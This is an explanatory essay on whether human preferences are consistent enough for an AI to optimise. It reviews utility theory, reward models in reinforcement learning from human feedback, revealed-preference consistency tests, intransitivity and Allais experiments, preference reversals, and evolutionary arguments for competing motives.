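# Whether human preferences are consistent enough for an AI to optimise

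## What it means for a person to have one utility function

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to options so that the option a person prefers always gets the higher number. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, adopted the idea because a machine can maximise a number. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), this is the field's dominant practice, and most methods for training chatbots on human judgements or inferring goals from behaviour assume that a utility function, or something like it, describes human preferences well.

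A person might ask an assistant on Sunday afternoon to help them get to sleep by eleven, then ask it at midnight on Monday for another episode. Both requests are sincere. The assistant can satisfy one preference by playing the episode or the other by declining. "Satisfy this person's preferences" is a definite instruction only if both requests reflect a single ranking that includes both one more episode with six hours' sleep and no episode with seven.

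A preference here means a person's ranking of one option above another, whether shown in a choice, stated in words or held on reflection. Schools differ over which of these is basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choice, while many economists work with revealed preference, the assumption that a person's choices show their preferences. On the economists' reading, the midnight request shows what the person preferred at midnight.

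### Four conditions on preferences

Write A ≼ B for "the person ranks B at least as high as A". Completeness requires that for any two options, A ≼ B or B ≼ A, or both, in which case the person is indifferent. Someone who can rank any two films for tonight has complete preferences over films. Larger choices are harder to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a person choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. The person may think neither is better, but also not think they are equal. If preferences are defined by what a person chooses, as in revealed preference, completeness holds automatically, because the person must end up with one of the options. If preferences are judgements, the person may not have made one, and many philosophers think rationality does not require them to. These philosophers require only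 that the person could fill the gaps later without breaking the other conditions.

Transitivity requires that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. A person who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, should like tea at least as much as juice. In an example from the Stanford entry that challenges this requirement, a buyer compares the first car with the second on speed, the second with the third on safety, and the first with the third on looks. The philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why such comparisons must be transitive. John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive by its meaning, so a buyer whose judgement changes with the comparison has not yet described the cars fully. A practical worry is that a trader could charge a person with circular preferences for each swap around the circle.

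Preferences over a finite set of options can be represented by a function u, with u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B, if and only if they are complete and transitive. The numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same preferences as 1, 2, 900. Their averages are therefore meaningless. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 leaves the order unchanged, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 against 3. An assistant that does not know how an evening will turn out needs numbers whose averages are meaningful, which requires the preferences to cover gambles and meet two further conditions.

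Continuity requires that if A ≼ B ≼ C, some gamble between A and C is as good as getting B for certain. Many people say no chance of winning $10 could justify any risk of death. Yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, accepting a tiny risk of a fatal accident.

Independence requires that if A ≼ B, then mixing each with the same chance of the same third thing does not change their order. A diner who prefers soup to salad should also prefer "heads soup, tails pizza" to "heads salad, tails pizza". People violate this condition in a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. One ticket is drawn from a hundred. The first option pays $2,400 on every ticket, while the second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the sure $2,400. But if the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 in both options pay nothing instead, many of the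 same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prizes, even though the same change was made to both options. One common explanation is regret, since winning nothing hurts more when the alternative was certain.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences over gambles meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that, for any gambles L and M,

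L ≼ M exactly when Σ pᵢ·u(oᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ·u(oᵢ),

where L yields outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ and M yields it with probability qᵢ. In words, the person ranks gambles by their average utility. The function is fixed except for its zero and its unit: if u works, so does a·u + b for any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Utility of this sort is cardinal, because the distances between the numbers mean something. Suppose the would-be early sleeper ranks a full night above one episode, and one episode above staying up until three. Give the full night 1 and three o'clock 0. If the person is indifferent between one episode for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the full night, the episode scores 3/4. A coherent set of preferences is one that a single utility function can represent, and for choices under risk this is the function meant.

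A person who meets the theorem's conditions chooses as if maximising u, but need not compute utilities. Utility is also not the same as pleasure, since someone may put a high number on keeping a painful promise. The encyclopedia article *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* adds that the numbers are cardinal only with respect to gambles. They do not allow comparisons between people, because one person's 1 may be a wonderful outcome and another's only the best of several bad ones. The theorem is not evidence that real people meet its conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded, in a passage quoted at the start of *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither rank two options nor call them equal.

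It also leaves open how finely to describe the options. If "an episode at midnight after a bad Monday" counts as a different option from "an episode", the person in the example has contradicted nothing. The Stanford entry raises the worry that, with enough redescription, no preferences could ever fail the test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point with a degenerate function that gives a utility of one to exactly the sequence of actions a person took. Such a function exists whatever the person does, but it is useless for their next decision. An AI needs a function over fairly ordinary descriptions that carries over to choices the person has not yet faced.

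### One score for every answer

Chatbot developers look for such a function with a reward model, a model that they train on human comparisons to give each AI output a single score. They then train the chatbot towards high-scoring outputs, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

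where r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as the binary logit, a model of choice between two alternatives. It tolerates a good deal of inconsistency, since the person may pick the lower-scoring answer now and then.

A model that gives each answer a single score, r, cannot represent a stable cycle of preferences. It predicts that a person will choose a over b more than half the time only when r(a) is greater than r(b). A person who usually prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a), which no three numbers satisfy. If the person shows each of these preferences 70% of the time, and each pair is compared equally often, the model fits best when it gives all three answers the same score and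 predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for someone who was indifferent.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to comparisons in which different attributes dominate, as with the car buyer. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the score but add a second term that can represent cycles. This improved results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23% with one small language model. The gain is modest, and it is weak evidence about any single person, because preference datasets commonly pool many people's choices, and rankings that are consistent individually can form a cycle when combined.

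The formula also infers how much better one answer is from how often people choose it, which can be misleading. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake or without dangerous medical advice, so the two corrections earn the same gap in score. They prove that no training method that relies only on "this one is better" judgements can always find the model its developer would most prefer. They instead asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better answer, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons, though the test favoured it because it had been trained on the quantity it had to predict. Similarly, knowing that the late-night viewer picks the episode on nine nights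 out of ten tells us little about how much the lost sleep matters to them.

### Four ways to fall short

The midnight request does not match Sunday's, but a mismatch can have several causes, and an assistant that confuses them will respond badly.

An inconsistent answer may be random error, where the person has a stable ranking but sometimes picks the wrong option. These errors go in both directions, so they average out over many answers. For this reason, *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences of language models, records how often a respondent picks each option over repeated questions rather than treating one answer as final. A reward model handles this case well. The assistant needs more answers, and perhaps a confirmation before it takes any action with serious consequences.

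A person may give inconsistent answers because the questions are worded differently. "Next episode?" and "Stay up until one?" can describe the same act and draw different replies. Repeating a question does not help, because its wording biases the answer the same way each time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that up to 60% of feedback gave contradictory preferences depending on whether annotators rated answers singly or ranked them against each other. In a small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved ratings by an average of 17.7 points out of 100. The survey had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, and only one pair gave a significant result, so it is closer to an illustration than a measurement. An assistant can word a question in several ways and see which answer stays the same. Averaging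 the answers does not fully solve the problem, because the result still depends on who chose the wordings.

A person may also have no ranking to report. An hour of company from a favourite show and an hour of sleep are good in different ways, and the person may never have settled which matters more. If they were indifferent, a small bonus, such as a slightly shorter episode, would decide the matter, but someone with no ranking may still be unable to say which they prefer. Nielsen and Rigotti let 639 people say that they did not know which of two gambles they preferred; 39% said so at least once, though in only about 3% of comparisons overall. When the same people had to choose, circular preferences became far more common, and missing rankings and indifference accounted for about a third of them. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports that about half of its subjects behaved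 as if their preferences were incomplete, a pattern that mistakes in choosing could not explain.

One way to model a gap in a person's preferences is to replace the single utility function with a set of them and rank A above B only when every function in the set does. An assistant should therefore accept "I can't say" as an answer and not record a forced choice as a preference. Whether it should offer information depends on the source of the gap. Facts help a person who is unsure how tired they will be, but do little for someone who is unsure how much tiredness matters. Most of the gaps that Nielsen and Rigotti found seem to have been of the second kind, because people who were certain of the odds reported gaps nearly as often as people who were not.

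The remaining possibility is a standing conflict between motives, a motive being a psychological system that pushes behaviour towards one kind of goal, such as food, safety or status. In this case the person answers firmly however the question is worded, but gives one answer in the afternoon and the opposite answer at midnight. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model of an online platform, an impulsive part of the user continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking part decides whether to continue only when the current item does not. Even a platform run solely for its users' happiness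 can therefore mistake a long session for a good one if it measures only how long they stay.

More data would measure a conflict of this kind more exactly but would not resolve it. The assistant needs some view about which motive to serve, or how much weight to give each, and the record of choices does not contain one. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking part holds the person's actual preferences. They acknowledge that this is a choice of perspective, and someone who finds their planning self somewhat overly critical might well reject it.

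### Coherent enough for what

Coherence is therefore a matter of degree. One rough measure is the share of a person's comparisons that the best single ranking gets right, and a person can fall short of 100% and still be easy to serve. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple gambles. But when they hid some of the payoffs and made others convoluted, the share of people reporting at least one gap in their preferences rose from 39% to 76%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that utility functions are at best approximations, and that reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Picking a film for tonight is probably such a task, but managing someone's evenings for a year probably isn't.

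The same inconsistency in a person's preferences also does far more damage when the optimiser is stronger. A host who misreads a guest refills one bowl of chips. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing from an immense stock of content to a host who can engineer the chips so that the guest eats as many as possible.

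## How consistent people's choices are when tested

Economists need only a list of a person's purchases and the prices at the time to test whether the person's choices fit a single utility function. Suppose someone has 10 to spend each week on two goods. In the first week, the first good costs 1 and the second costs 2, and they buy two of the first and four of the second, written (2,4). In the second week, the prices are 2 and 1, and they buy (4,2). They spend exactly 10 each week, but the basket they bought in the other week would have cost only 8. If they would rather have more than less, their choice in the first week implies that they prefer (2,4) to (4,2), and their choice in the second implies the opposite.

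### Afriat's index

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this one, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. If a person buys basket xᵢ at prices pᵢ when they could have afforded basket xⱼ (pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ), the purchase directly reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ. A chain of such comparisons from xᵢ to xⱼ reveals the preference indirectly. GARP holds if, whenever the purchases reveal a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ, directly or indirectly, xᵢ cost at least as much as xⱼ when the person bought xⱼ.

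The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function ranks each basket at least as high as everything else the person could have afforded that day. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) sets out an equivalent condition that a computer can check. Each purchase needs a utility number uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, roughly the worth of extra money on that occasion, such that for every pair

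uⱼ − uᵢ ≤ λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

In the example this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no such numbers exist.

A single contradiction is enough to fail GARP, so Afriat also proposed a way to measure how serious the failure is. A basket counts as passed up only if it cost no more than e times what the person spent, where e is a number between 0 and 1. Afriat's efficiency index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, an e of 0.9 puts the cut-off at 9, and both baskets cost 8, so the contradiction remains. An e of 0.8 lowers the cut-off to 8, and the contradiction disappears because neither basket costs strictly less than that. The index is therefore 0.8, which economists usually take to mean that the person wasted up to 20% of their budget. If they had bought (4,3) in the first week and (3,4) in the second,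 they would have scored 1, because each basket would have cost 11 in the week they didn't buy it.

As *Revealed Rationality* points out, the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a basket the person passed up cost exactly as much as the one they bought. A more serious limitation is that foolish choices can also get a perfect score, as one of the largest experiments shows.

### Large tests

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran the test on 1,182 adults from a panel representative of Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online. In each choice, they divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to be picked. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one choice to the next. The computer then paid each person for one of their choices, at 25 euro cents a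 point.

The average index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. In a 2011 draft, Choi and colleagues reported that 45% of people scored above 0.95 and 23% never contradicted themselves. Most of the Dutch subjects were therefore much more consistent than random choosers.

Older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower for consistency than the young, people on low incomes 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes, people with less education 2.6 points lower than those with more, and women 2.4 points lower than men. Choi and colleagues also found that when the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth than others with similar incomes, education and occupations. This main estimate is based on 517 households and can't establish that more consistent choices made anyone richer, but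 it barely changed after also controlling for past income and similar factors.

Someone who puts every point in the left-hand account every time gets a perfect consistency score because they never contradict themselves, but in many rounds they buy the more expensive of two equally likely payouts. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. A person who cares only about money and odds should make the mirrored choice too. On the combined data, the average consistency index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

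Newer experiments have found similar results. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed 154 people who each made 50 choices among three accounts, two of which had unknown odds. Only 20 people were perfectly consistent, but the median person needed a budget cut of just 3.6% to remove every contradiction. When the researchers required the choices to fit an average of utilities over three equally likely outcomes, only 29% of people scored above 0.9. Scores were much the same in a matching experiment where everyone knew all the odds.

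That drop does not necessarily confirm the old complaint against independence, the condition that Allais attacked. *Ever Since Allais*, by the same team (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025), tested all the conditions together under known odds. It found that for the vast majority of people, departures from independence were small compared with departures from the more basic conditions of completeness, transitivity and monotonicity (taking the gamble that offers at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff).

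### From the laboratory to the supermarket

In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two settings directly. They recruited 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, gave them 22 choices between accounts like the Dutch ones, and calculated a second index from their monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. The averages were almost identical, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shop, but a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other.

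The matching averages are also misleading. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares among the prices that person had faced, and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than nearly all the shuffled ones. By this standard, 77% of people were approximately maximising a utility function in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket. Someone who spends about half their money on meat whatever it costs will seldom make inconsistent choices, but they may not be responding to prices at all.

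Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, found a far lower average index of 0.508 among 1,664 Danish households, whose daily purchases were recorded by barcode through 2015. Taken literally, that means households waste nearly half of their shopping budget. Earlier studies of grocery data found averages of 0.97 and 0.99, but they combined purchases into months and products into a few broad groups. Crawford and Pless had about five times as many observations per household, and each additional observation is another chance to find a contradiction.

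It is hard to accept the literal reading of the index, that households waste half their money. On a typical day a household buys about eight products, and nobody recorded what it would have paid for the rest. About 98% of the prices were missing, and Crawford and Pless filled them in with random draws from the prices recorded for other purchases of the same item. Needs also change between trips. Suppose a household buys towels for 10 on a day when soap costs 9, and soap for 10 on a day when towels cost 9. This violates GARP, but the household may have just run out of different things. Crawford and Pless reply that their method lets a household aim for more satisfaction on some days than on others, but that does not remove this contradiction. They also argue that the index is not purely an artefact of the data, because households that reported more stress and money worries scored higher. That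 is a reason to think the index measures something real about households, though not necessarily how much money they waste.

An AI system would learn from data more like supermarket purchase records than laboratory results. If people who choose consistently in a budgeting game do not also do so in their weekly shop, there is little reason to expect one consistency score to apply to how a person spends their evenings, eats and saves.

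### Do people prefer in circles?

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed an experiment to produce circular preferences, using five gambles. The chance of winning rose in steps of 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell in steps of 25 cents, from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the odds as slices of a circle, which looked almost the same for neighbouring gambles, so a person might reasonably go by the prize and take the $5.00 gamble over the $4.75 one, the $4.75 over the $4.50, and so on. But the difference in odds between the first and last gambles was plain, so the same person might take the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one. Several participants did choose in this way. Tversky had picked his participants from a larger group because they seemed inclined to choose this way, so the experiment shows that the pattern can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

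People do not always give the same answer twice, as Tversky himself noted, so he looked at majorities. A person violated transitivity by his standard if they chose a over b at least half the time, b over c at least half the time, but c over a more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that this standard can convict someone who never has a circular preference at all. Imagine a person who is in one of three moods, equally often:

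- a over b over c
- b over c over a
- c over a over b

In each mood, this person ranks the three options consistently. But they pick a over b in two moods out of three, b over c in two, and c over a in two, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

A stricter test is whether P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) is between 1 and 2. Any mixture of rankings must pass, because each ranking satisfies either one or two of the three comparisons. The moody person scores exactly 2 and passes. Someone who chooses a over b, b over c and c over a 70% of the time each, the case wrongly represented as indifference in a reward model, scores 2.1 and fails. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied models of this kind to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, many of the data sets were compatible with transitive preferences.

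Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that a person draws a fresh ranking at random for every choice. People might instead keep one ranking for a while and make mistakes in applying it, so the same choice percentages could result from quite different behaviour. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, used data from six replications of Tversky's task to fit a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time. The model fitted most individuals very well, and many of them broke Tversky's majority rule in the way it predicted. This is better evidence for real cycles than a count of violations, since preferences that vary at random would not obviously produce the predicted pattern. Still, Regenwetter and colleagues say that a person whose preferences are transitive can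 also break the majority rule.

Stable cycles are probably much rarer than Tversky's experiment made them seem. This only partly helps an AI, because a person whose ranking changes from hour to hour has a utility function at every moment, but it changes too, and an assistant would still have to decide which moment's preferences to act on.

### The Allais choices, with the arithmetic

People who take the sure $2,400 in Allais's problem, if they are maximising average utility, must have

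u(2400) > 0.33·u(2500) + 0.66·u(2400) + 0.01·u(0).

Subtracting 0.66·u(2400) from both sides leaves

0.34·u(2400) > 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0).

In the second problem, where 66 of the tickets pay nothing, many of the same people switch to the $2,500 prizes. That requires

0.33·u(2500) + 0.67·u(0) > 0.34·u(2400) + 0.66·u(0),

and subtracting 0.66·u(0) gives the previous inequality the other way round. Set u(0) to 0 and u(2500) to 1. The first choice requires u(2400) to be above 33/34, or about 0.971, and the second requires it to be below. No attitude to risk can make both true, because the utility function was free to take any shape. The money at stake is small. The option with the $2,500 prizes is worth $9 more on average in both problems ($2,409 against $2,400, then $825 against $816).

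If independence holds, the difference in utility between the two options is the same in both problems, so people who make careless mistakes equally often in each should switch from safe to risky about as often as from risky to safe. If one kind of switch is more common, either people value certainty for its own sake or they make more mistakes in one problem than in the other. The second explanation is plausible, since a sure $2,400 requires no calculation.

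Experience seems to make people's choices somewhat more consistent. In *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, List and Haigh gave an Allais problem to students and to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. Both groups sometimes made choices that violated expected utility theory, but the traders did so less often. The traders may have learned to choose more consistently on the job, or people who were already more consistent may have become traders.

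### Preference reversals

The tests so far all ask people to choose. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared choosing with pricing. A pair of bets might be a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, each worth $9 on average. Many people choose the likely win from such a pair but set a higher selling price for the long shot. Someone who chooses the likely win, but prices it at $7 and the long shot at $12, has circular preferences. They prefer the likely win to the long shot, value the long shot the same as $12, prefer $12 to $7, and value $7 the same as the likely win.

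Preference reversals worried economists, who infer values from both prices and choices. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. They looked for faults in the original experiments, such as weak financial incentives, and corrected for them, but the reversals persisted. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went about equally in both directions, as one would expect from ordinary mistakes, whereas the original reversals went mostly one way.

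Psychologists commonly explain the reversals by attention. Asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the $90, while asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. This explanation led to a broader claim that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind, because they have no stored value to retrieve. Grether and Plott wrote their paper to discredit this line of research, and it later reappeared in a collection titled *The Construction of Preference*.

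The strong form of the claim is that people have no preference until they are asked. The weaker form is that they have rough values with gaps, which the question fills. The weaker form explains the evidence well enough. Preference reversals are easiest to produce between options that are close in value, and people already know that they prefer $90 to $10 without having to price a bet.

Constructed preferences can also look consistent. Chen and colleagues cite work by Dan Ariely and others in which arbitrary starting numbers swayed the prices people gave, but people then responded sensibly to changes in quantity and quality. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, about a quarter of the participants stayed close to an even split whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this with their own money at risk, 45% also did it when dividing money with a stranger, compared with 20%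 of the others. People who split evenly may have been following a rule that suited the way the choices were displayed. Such a rule can earn a high efficiency score, so a high score is evidence of an orderly procedure and only indirectly of a settled preference.

### Perhaps the questions are just hard

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, proposed that many famous anomalies have little to do with risk. People tend to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, a pattern called probability weighting, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Economists usually treat these patterns as tastes. Oprea asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and what he called mirrors. The mirror of that lottery pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain, but its description looks as complicated as the lottery's. Because the payment is certain,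 attitudes to risk can't affect how much people value it.

People valued the mirrors almost exactly as they valued the lotteries. On the mirrors, they showed apparent probability weighting even though there were no probabilities, and apparent loss aversion even though nobody could lose. People who made larger errors on the mirrors also tended to show larger anomalies on the lotteries. If this is right, an AI that learned a user's "risk preferences" from such answers would mostly learn how the user copes with awkward arithmetic.

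In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu challenged the result, and Simonsohn described the dispute on the blog Data Colada. They pointed out that 75% of Oprea's participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. These participants chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. When the critics excluded these participants and looked at the median answer, the anomaly in the mirrors seemed to vanish. They concluded that a confusing design had produced the finding. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the anomaly remains in the smaller group's mean answer, and that the median describes these data badly.

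A made-up case shows how both could be right about the numbers. Suppose three-quarters of people value the mirror correctly at $2.50 and the rest answer at random between $0 and $25. The median is $2.50, the correct value, but the mean is 0.75 × 2.50 + 0.25 × 12.50 = $5.00, which is double. For a mirror worth $22.50, the mean would be $20.00, which is too low. Confusion in a minority is enough to make the average look like probability weighting, because people guessing at a value near the bottom of the scale will mostly guess too high, and people guessing at one near the top will mostly guess too low.

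The exchange does not prove the strong claim that complexity alone explains how people choose under risk. People who understand the task may still have real attitudes to risk. But it weakens any argument that infers a preference directly from an anomaly in people's average choices, including arguments based on the older experiments.

### Which kind of failure each result shows

A low efficiency index does not show why a person's choices were inconsistent. Choi and colleagues mention calculation errors, shortcuts and framing as possible causes, along with influences missing from the data, such as the time, that change what the person wants. The table matches the results to the four kinds of failure that matter to an assistant: random error, sensitivity to wording, the lack of a ranking, and a lasting conflict between motives.

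| Result | Likeliest failure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions in budgeting experiments | Random error | Dembo and colleagues read direct contradictions between two choices as missing rankings |
| Contradictions in Danish shopping | Unclear | Guessed prices and changing needs could produce many of them |
| Tversky's circles | Random error, or a ranking that varies | Some individuals circle as a model of attribute comparison predicts |
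| Allais choices | None of the four fits well | A person may hold these preferences firmly, and they still have no average-utility function |
| Preference reversals | Sensitivity to wording, probably where a ranking is missing | Practice and feedback reduce them |
| Misvalued mirrors | Sensitivity to wording, with random error | Many participants misunderstood the task |

Tests show little sign of lasting conflict within a person's preferences, partly because of how the tests are designed. Most involve choices between sums of money, made in a single sitting, when hunger and tiredness don't affect the choice. Supermarket data show a faint sign of such conflict. Chen and colleagues found that a person's purchases at mealtimes and at other times of day were harder to fit with one utility function than two random halves of the same person's shopping. The difference was half a percentage point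 of the budget.

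## Why natural selection might produce several motives instead of one goal

Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect lasting conflict between motives, even though choice experiments show little sign of it. Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, which sounds like a single goal, but the minds it produced need not have that goal or any other single one. The argument has four premises:

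1. Selection preserves traits that led to more surviving descendants in past environments.
2. No ancestral brain could work out how each act would affect its number of descendants.
3. Selection therefore preserved responses to cues that usually went along with reproductive success, such as sweetness or a baby's cry, and each response came to fit one recurring problem.
4. Two cues can call for incompatible acts at the same moment, and a cue can lose its connection with reproductive success when the environment changes.

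If all four are true, people should have several motives that sometimes pull against each other.

### From reproduction to appetite

The argument comes mainly from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) distinguishes evolution, a process that acts across generations, from the mechanisms inside one animal. It argues that some biologists confused the two when they reasoned that organisms must be striving to maximise fitness (roughly, reproductive success) because evolution maximises it. People receive their genes at conception, from a process that had no information about the world they would live in. If their behaviour still helps them reproduce, it is because present conditions happen to resemble past ones.

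The second premise holds even for a clever animal, because offspring are too few to learn from. In an example from Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, option A yields one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while option B has the odds the other way round. An individual tries each option once, keeps whichever produced more, and chooses at random after a tie. Ties happen 4/9 of the time, so the individual settles on A with probability

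(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 4/9) = 2/3.

A third of these experimenters end up with the worse option, so as a group they average 14/9, or about 1.56, offspring after the trial. Individuals born with a preference for A average 5/3, or about 1.67. Over ten generations, the group born with the preference would grow about twice as much as the experimenters.

An inborn preference of this kind is a response to a cue. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for such responses. Taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before natural selection can eliminate the animal through poisoning. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, compare the mind's responses to the eye, whose lens, iris and retina all fit the properties of light because selection kept one small improvement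 after another. They expect equally specialised machinery for finding food, choosing mates and noticing threats. They acknowledge that hardly anyone had yet studied psychological mechanisms in this way outside perception and language, so the comparison was partly a prediction.

The best-known line from that chapter is that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation executer responds in ways that worked for its ancestors, whether or not they work now. Taste is the usual example. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, add that several rules may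 do equally well in the environment where they evolved but very differently in a new one. Selection could not have favoured the rule that does better in the new environment, because the rules had worked equally well until then.

These premises do not show that anyone's choices will be inconsistent. A brain might add up all its competing motives before acting, and choices based on that sum could be consistent. Tooby and Cosmides themselves list "motivational arbitration", the settling of competition between motives, among the ancient problems that selection should have solved. Heylighen denies that evolution combined its selectors into a single utility function. On his account, newer selectors such as foresight sit above older ones such as pain, and something like a discussion in conscious thought resolves conflicts between them. He does not prove this, and if the discussion always gave the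 same considerations the same weight, it would be hard to tell apart from a sum.

### Two meanings of "module"

Whether different motives combine to produce sensible choices depends on how much information the systems behind them share. Psychologists have argued about this in debates about modularity, where they have used "module" to mean two different things.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor introduced the idea to cognitive science in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Fodor's modules each handle one kind of information, work fast and automatically, have their own place in the brain and, most importantly, are isolated from the rest of what the person knows. Visual illusions are the standard example: two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Fodor thought that only peripheral systems such as perception were modular, not reasoning or decision-making, so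 his theory gives no direct reason to expect modules for wants.

H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban (2006) defined a module by its function, as any mechanism specialised for a task. How isolated a module is must be determined case by case. Ilie and Jaeggi (2025), in *The modular mind and psychiatry*, adopt this definition and describe a module as having an input, a set of processing rules and an output. A threat detector of this kind probably draws on movement, memory and emotion, which Fodor's criteria would rule out. Ilie and Jaeggi also use the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between what a module evolved to process and what it processes now. Face recognition evolved for faces but also responds to caricatures, and an appetite might similarly respond to foods our ancestors never encountered.

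Fodor's definition makes inner conflict easy to explain, because a hunger system isolated from the rest of the mind could not take into account a person's decision to diet. Barrett and Kurzban's definition is much easier to defend but predicts less, since specialised parts can still work together, as the heart and lungs do.

In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), Kurzban tries to derive inconsistent wants from the second definition. He argues that selection built many specialised systems and connected them only where a connection was useful. One person can therefore hold contradictory beliefs and aims in systems that don't share information. Which systems are active depends on the surroundings and the state of the body, so a person ranks the same options differently at different times. Kurzban concludes that there may be no answer to what someone "really" prefers, because there is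 no central self for the preference to belong to. He compares the part of the mind that explains our behaviour to a government's press secretary, who has to defend policies someone else made.

This argument depends mainly on the claim that connections between motives are missing, which specialisation alone does not establish. Establishing it requires showing, for a particular pair of motives, that information available to one does not reach the other. When someone orders a salad because they remember the diet they planned on Sunday, the information has evidently passed from one motive to the other.

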